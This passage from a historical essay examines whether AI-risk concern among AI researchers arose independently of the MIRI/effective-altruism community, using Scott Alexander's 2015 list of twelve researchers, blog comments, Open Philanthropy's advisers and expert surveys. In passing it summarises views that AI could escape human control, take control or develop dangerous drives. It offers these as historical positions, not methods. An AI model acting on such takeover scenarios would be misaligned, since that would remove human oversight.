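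To qualify, a person had to be involved in AI and machine learning, and be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist at a big company. The person also had to have taken a firm position, more than once, on "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The singularity is the idea that machines will one day improve so fast that the world changes in ways no one can predict. Because Alexander wrote "and/or", someone who expected superhuman machines soon could qualify without thinking them dangerous.

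The list's seniority rule excluded all the graduate students. Russell is the only main figure from 2013 to 2015 on the list, so it cannot show whether the AI risk community presented Krueger, Christiano or Evans as its own.

Alexander dated few of the statements he quoted. The table orders his twelve names by the earliest dated evidence of each person's view.

| Person | Earliest dated sign | View |
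|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1951 | Thinking machines would outstrip people and at some stage take control |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine would cause an intelligence explosion |
| Hans Moravec | Late 1990s | Robots will surpass people by 2050 and are their rightful heirs |
| Andrew Davison | 2006, by his own account | Superhuman AI might arrive in 20 to 30 years; he gives few opinions on whether this is good |
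| Shane Legg | 2008 | Superintelligence could bring disaster or prosperity, depending on preparation |
| Steve Omohundro | 2008 | Advanced AI systems will tend to develop certain dangerous drives |
| David McAllester | 2008 to 2009 | Self-improving machines are inevitable and very dangerous, but early ones will be safe |
| Marcus Hutter | 2012 | A singularity may come this century, and the value of a single life may drop |
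| Jürgen Schmidhuber | 2012 | An intelligence explosion is likely within decades if trends continue |
| Stuart Russell | 2013, having raised the question in 1995 | A capable machine with the wrong objective could end the species |
| Richard Sutton | January 2015 | AI will escape human control, and people will inevitably matter less |
| Murray Shanahan | Book due in August 2015 | The singularity is both a threat to humanity's existence and an opportunity |

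Turing, Good and Moravec had published their views before MIRI existed. Dates alone don't establish whether the other nine reached their views independently, but some of their statements suggest what influenced them. Omohundro cited Yudkowsky's call for Friendly AI, and McAllester wrote that it seemed prudent to consider "the issue of friendly AI". Russell credited Omohundro and Bostrom. Davison, a professor of robot vision, pointed to Ray Kurzweil's book on the singularity and to the progress he had seen in his own field.

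Omohundro is a strange choice for a list of outside experts, because his 2008 paper supplied one of the community's central arguments. He was an AI researcher and former professor who had worked on machine vision and lip-reading robots, so he is a counterexample to the claim that no expert was worried. But citing him as independent support for an argument from his own paper comes close to counting the same opinion twice.

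Alexander credited the field rather than the AI risk community, writing that AI researchers had been "instrumental in raising issues about AI risk and superintelligence from the very beginning". This is nearly the opposite of what the outsider reading alleges.

### What the twelve believed

Five of the ten living researchers (Russell, McAllester, Legg, Omohundro and Shanahan) clearly described a serious danger in the passages Alexander chose. Shanahan's passage came from the publisher's description of a book not yet published. The other five mostly predicted very capable machines, and their attitudes to that prospect varied widely.

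According to the description of his book that Alexander quoted, Moravec expected a universe full of "unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be as far above people's as people's are above those of bacteria, and he looked forward to it. Most of the AI risk community would have called that a catastrophe. Sutton, who spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, said that enslaving superintelligent machines would turn them into adversaries, and he wanted social, legal, political and cultural arrangements to make sure things worked out well. But he considered it inevitable that "conventional humans will be less important". He agreed with MIRI that people might lose control, but seems to have had a different idea of what a good outcome would be.

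Schmidhuber said Russell's concerns seemed reasonable and suggested a technical answer, a theoretical program he had designed called a Gödel machine. It rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is good according to its original utility function, so its designers have one chance to give it the right one. But Schmidhuber added that other people would give their machines different utility functions, and that the machines would compete. A Slate Star Codex reader pointed out that machines that skip the proofs might outcompete those that wait for them.

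In his entry on Good, Alexander quoted the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added the condition in the comments. Good therefore saw the control problem in 1965, but Alexander also quoted his view that humanity's survival depended on building such a machine early.

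Some readers objected to particular names. One thought McAllester did not belong, because he wanted researchers to build general AI first and then experiment on it to learn how to make later versions safe. This fairly summarizes the blog post that Alexander quoted, in which McAllester wrote that the early stages would be safe and an excellent test bed. Others suggested additions. One proposed Larry Wasserman, a statistician, and Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, both of whom had answered questions about AI risk. Both expected machines to go from human-level to superhuman intelligence within days or years, but Wasserman put the chance of human extinction below 1%, and Nilsson below 0.01% for this century.

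Alexander was not sure he could count Wasserman "on our side or any side". But Wasserman expected human-level AI fairly soon and very rapid progress after that, so he seems to meet the published criteria at least as well as Davison did. Alexander's hesitation suggests that he thought of it as a list of people worried about AI, even though he had written a looser rule. The reader who had proposed Nilsson replied that Nilsson wanted safety research to begin at once, and that he might have based his low figure on the assumption that the research would succeed.

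### Which part of the argument did they support?

In the comments, Alexander set out his own case for working on AI risk in five steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

- People will eventually create human-level AI, unless they destroy themselves or abandon science: 95%.
- They will then create AI far beyond human level: 95%.
- That AI will become powerful enough for the future of human life to depend on its values: 95%.
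- Researchers will not be able to solve the problem the easy way, by adjusting the goals of early systems and then scaling those systems up: 50%.
- Research done now can help: 50%.

Multiplying these gives

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.21

which he rounded down to at least a 20% chance that present work could turn a bad outcome into a good one.

Most of the twelve supported the first two steps, and several supported the third. The dispute was mainly about the last two, for which the list provides much less support. McAllester's plan to experiment on early, safe machines amounts to a rejection of the fourth step. Ng objected mainly to the fifth, since he saw no productive way to work on the problem yet. Another reader objected to the fifth step for a different reason. He argued that an hour of research done close to the arrival of advanced AI might achieve a hundred times as much as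 an hour in 2015, so it is not enough for early research to be of some use. Alexander replied that people who start later know more but have less time, and that his last two estimates were meant to allow for this.

Alexander acknowledged part of this. He wrote that the two camps disagreed mainly about when to start preparing, and that both thought a few bright people should do preliminary work while nobody should panic or ban AI research. He quoted two supposed sceptics in support. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people should think about it, design precautions and set guidelines, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering became common. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had said the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small.

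These quotations are good evidence that LeCun and Horvitz were less dismissive than the press made them seem. They are weaker evidence that the two agreed with the community, because someone can approve of a little research as a precaution and still think the danger remote. Alexander also admitted that he had seen less evidence than he would like that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject understood the idea of a very rapid takeoff, "or really any of the technical work in this area". He was a supporter trying to show how much experts agreed, so if he had this impression in 2015, the community's technical research had probably not reached far into the field.

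The Future of Life Institute passed the list on to its readers in a simplified form. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, called the post a comprehensive review of prominent researchers' opinions, although Alexander had offered it as a "counter-list" to a one-sided article. She quoted his criteria in full, including the "and/or", but called the people he had chosen "the concerned researchers" and named none of them, so her readers could not tell that they included Moravec. She concluded that AI researchers agree "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good", a broad claim based on twelve chosen names and a few quotations from sceptics. This public account of the field's beliefs came from one of the newcomers, since Krakovna was then a doctoral student in statistics.

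### Experts who agreed, or members?

A reader using the name vV_Vv made the objection closest to the outsider reading. He accepted that most AI researchers took the risk seriously in a modest sense, since anyone who has written software knows how hard it is to make a program do what one intends. But he thought this differed significantly from supporting the AI risk movement, which had particular beliefs about how urgent the danger was, what research would help and who should do it. He argued that Alexander was using agreement with the modest claim to defend the movement's bolder claims. He also called it "a bit intellectually dishonest" to cite Turing and Good in support of a movement that began long after they wrote.

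Alexander replied with evidence of closer ties. Omohundro had cited Yudkowsky. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had called the Singularity Institute the leading organisation working on safe and beneficial AI in his dissertation, and had hoped to encourage more people to read researchers like Yudkowsky. Alexander added that Russell "serves on MIRI's advisory board".

The reply about Legg is convincing evidence of influence. The critic answered that Legg had founded DeepMind instead of working for MIRI, and inferred that Legg respected Yudkowsky but did not treat MIRI's mission as a priority. Both points can be true, since Legg was in contact with the community and then chose to build AI. His case therefore supports the engagement reading, even though he was not a member of MIRI.

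Alexander's claim that Russell had a role at MIRI is harder to accept, partly because Alexander had quoted Russell's web page in the same post. There Russell named the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, MIRI and FLI as organisations already considering how to gain the benefits of AI and avoid the risks, and added, "I serve on the Advisory Boards of CSER and FLI." Alexander gave no source or date for the MIRI role. Russell may have advised MIRI in some looser way that he did not list, his page may have been out of date, or Alexander may have confused the organisations. In its 2015 review, Open Philanthropy identified Russell as an adviser to CSER and mentioned no role at MIRI.

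If Alexander was wrong, this is a case of a supporter claiming an expert for MIRI. But the claim was one line in an argument in the comments on a blog post, and the post itself gave Russell's position in his own words. Russell also became more willing to acknowledge MIRI. When he surveyed work on the subject in a February 2014 interview, he mentioned neither MIRI nor the Future of Humanity Institute, but by May 2015 his page named both as groups working on the problem.

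A bet discussed in the comments also gives a rough idea of how much researchers who agreed with the AI risk community could still differ from its members. In December 2008, a LessWrong user who took part in the discussion as Unknowns had paid Yudkowsky $10. In return, Yudkowsky promised to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI without any attention to Friendliness and the world did not end. Leaving interest aside, the bet made sense for Yudkowsky only if he put the chance of having to pay below 1%. Unknowns argued that this made him much more extreme than almost any of the researchers on the list. That does not necessarily follow, as vV_Vv noted, because Yudkowsky might have accepted the same bet if he expected no such machine in his lifetime. But Yudkowsky joined the discussion to clarify the terms and wrote that he did expect the world to end if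 people built such a machine without a great deal of safety work. None of the listed researchers made such a definite prediction in the passages Alexander quoted.

### How the community described Steinhardt and Amodei

In January 2014, MIRI published notes on a meeting that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had held nearly three months earlier with Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky. In the introduction, MIRI described the latter three as "three additional members of the effective altruism community". The word "additional" implies that MIRI's own staff were members too, so MIRI was placing its critics in the same community as itself, though not in the same organisation. All five participants approved the summary of their disagreements before publication, but it is unclear whether they also approved the introduction.

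The description seems accurate. Amodei had helped host a meetup for readers of Yudkowsky's blog in 2008, and he and Steinhardt were discussing strategy with Karnofsky, whose organisation was at the centre of effective altruism. The description was not an attempt to borrow prestige, because Steinhardt was a graduate student and Amodei a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics. MIRI stated their positions in its list of participants and did not call them machine learning experts.

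Open Philanthropy had more to gain from presenting the two as experts. In its 2015 review, it relied on them as its scientific advisers to judge whether technical research could reduce the risk, which its own staff were less qualified to do. It wrote that the idea was intuitively plausible both to its staff and to its "main advisors on the topic at this time", meaning the two. It then listed research areas they had picked out, including how to build systems that detect when their predictions are likely to be wrong, systems whose decisions people can understand, and systems that keep working when conditions change.

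Open Philanthropy was using the two men as sources of independent judgement, and in its review it also credited each of them with ideas that did not come from MIRI. Steinhardt had suggested that people might gradually lose the ability to understand or intervene in complex automated systems, and so lose control of governments and economies that depended on them. Open Philanthropy gave the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading caused a sudden fall in share prices. Amodei had suggested that advanced AI in the hands of states, for instance in planning a military campaign, might be one of the most serious and least studied risks. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made this kind of risk a major focus.

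The two machine learning researchers who endorsed work on AI risk in the review were not entirely independent of the AI risk community. Both had been talking to it for years, which an outsider reading the review might not have known. Open Philanthropy did not hide this contact, since the review mentioned and cited the 2013 meeting. It still complained in the review that machine learning experts gave these risks little attention, so it evidently did not think that having two such advisers had solved the problem.

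### Did the names represent the field?

Alexander's list of twelve people refuted the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, though Russell alone would have been enough for that. It did not show that most researchers were worried, or even that many were, because either side could have found a dozen among thousands of researchers.

Several readers who knew the field thought the sceptics carried more weight. One objected to Alexander's complaint that journalists had cherry-picked Ng and LeCun, because both were leading figures in deep learning, then the most promising branch of machine learning. Another said the opinions that mattered most were those of Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Ng, none of whom is among the twelve. A doctoral student in the field said Hutter and Legg's theoretical work was closer to philosophy than science, though he agreed DeepMind was making real progress. He also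 noticed that the people on both sides were old, and he wanted a survey of junior professors.

Russell did not fill this gap, since Krueger's colleagues in Montreal had dismissed him as old-fashioned. Deep learning had some representation among the other names, as Schmidhuber was a pioneer of neural networks and Legg's company was using them. But the best-known figures were sceptical or undecided. In the passage Alexander quoted, LeCun cited Bengio for the view that there was plenty of time.

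Steinhardt joined the discussion and told Alexander that the list would be more persuasive if it included only people about as well known as Ng and LeCun. He offered to help choose them. He pointed to a letter on the benefits and risks of AI by Horvitz, a former president of the AAAI, and Tom Dietterich, its president at the time. He thought appeals to authority were a bad idea, but said that anyone who made one would have a stronger case citing those two or Russell than citing Ng. As he had with MIRI in 2014, Steinhardt was advising a member of the community on how to make its case credible to researchers in the field.

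Another reader raised the problem of selection, arguing that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who believe that microbes live on Mars are probably more likely to become experts on Mars. Alexander replied that his opponents could not fairly dismiss experts as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. This is a good answer to someone who uses both arguments, but it doesn't remove the bias. The bias probably matters more for the students than for Alexander's twelve, since Krueger, by his own account, entered the field partly because he was already worried.

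Surveys avoid some of these difficulties. Alexander cited one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers, on average, gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Carl Shulman, who had worked for MIRI, corrected him in the comments, noting that the figures combined several groups, including attendees of particular conferences, and that the group drawn from the 100 most cited authors in AI had given a median date of 2050. Alexander also warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to reply. He added that Bostrom and Muehlhauser both expected human-level AI later than the surveyed researchers, so predicting an early date did not indicate that someone belonged to the community.

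The open letter of January 2015 had far more signatories, but it is even less clear what their signatures meant. LeCun had signed it, as Shulman pointed out, and it claimed only that research on making AI robust and beneficial was important and timely. The accompanying list of research topics included economic and legal questions, and signing did not mean thinking every topic equally urgent. Alexander agreed, and wrote that nearly every sceptic who had called AI risk unimportant had also signed. Although he was an advocate of the cause, he declined to claim the support of the thousands of researchers who had signed. He said he was trying hard to avoid fringe movements' habit of treating anyone who once sat through one of their talks without objecting as a kind of supporter.

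Open Philanthropy was also unsure what the signatures meant, but it saw reason to lean towards concern either way. If the signatories really did support research on losing control of advanced AI, it reasoned, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they had signed without engaging with the question, the people best placed to examine the risk might not be doing so.

An argument that reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts deserves some suspicion, but this one can be defended because the facts bear on different questions. Support from experts is evidence that the danger is real. If it is real, extra research would be more valuable when experts are inattentive, since their inattention is evidence that the subject is neglected, but that inattention does nothing to show that the danger exists. Only expert support would help to show that the field agreed with the community,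 and Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the field's experts were supportive. Researchers also asked for nearly $100 million in total from FLI's grant program, but this is similarly ambiguous because people apply for grants for many reasons.

The clearest public dispute about expert opinion came in 2016. That March, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, the AAAI asked its 193 fellows when they thought superintelligence as Bostrom defined it would arrive. Eighty replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni (2016) combined the last two groups and wrote that for 92.5% of respondents superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

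Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expects it in 30 years can be very worried, and Russell had answered "more than 25 years". They were right about what the survey measured. Etzioni's figures are still useful evidence that few of these senior researchers expected superintelligence within a generation, but neither he nor his critics had a figure for how many of the 80 were worried. Grace and colleagues (2024) later asked about danger directly in a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and found that between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as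 human extinction.

### Later histories

Sympathetic histories tend to credit the community with keeping the subject alive when almost nobody in AI would discuss it. The best evidence for this is that people who joined later cited its early papers, in works including Russell's textbook and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Not all of these histories give the community the main role. Burden also credited deep learning, and the 2018 blog post on machine learning safety credited researchers inside the field.

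Critics of the community have mostly argued that it had too much influence, not that it later claimed influence it never had. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority) and the study of existential risk are foundations of the field. It describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions help to sustain a community that produces its own research. Its best point for this dispute is that agreement within such a network is weak evidence, because members read one another's work and often depend on the same funders. This would apply more to Steinhardt, Amodei and Christiano than to Russell, who had a long career and a reputation before he met any of them.

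In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence comes from a group of related ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, which they trace to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. If they are right, the community's ideas helped to shape the companies that build advanced AI as well as the research on its dangers. Legg's path from reading Yudkowsky to founding DeepMind fits this account. But their argument is about where ideas came from, and it does not settle how Russell or Krueger became worried.

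Both criticisms therefore depend on there being a good deal of contact between the community and people who work on AI, which favours the engagement reading even though the critics regard the contact as harmful. No critic seems to have claimed outright that these researchers came to the concern by themselves and the community then took the credit, which is the outsider reading. vV_Vv came closest in May 2015, when he objected to the use of experts' names to support a movement they had not joined, but he did not say where those experts had got their concern.
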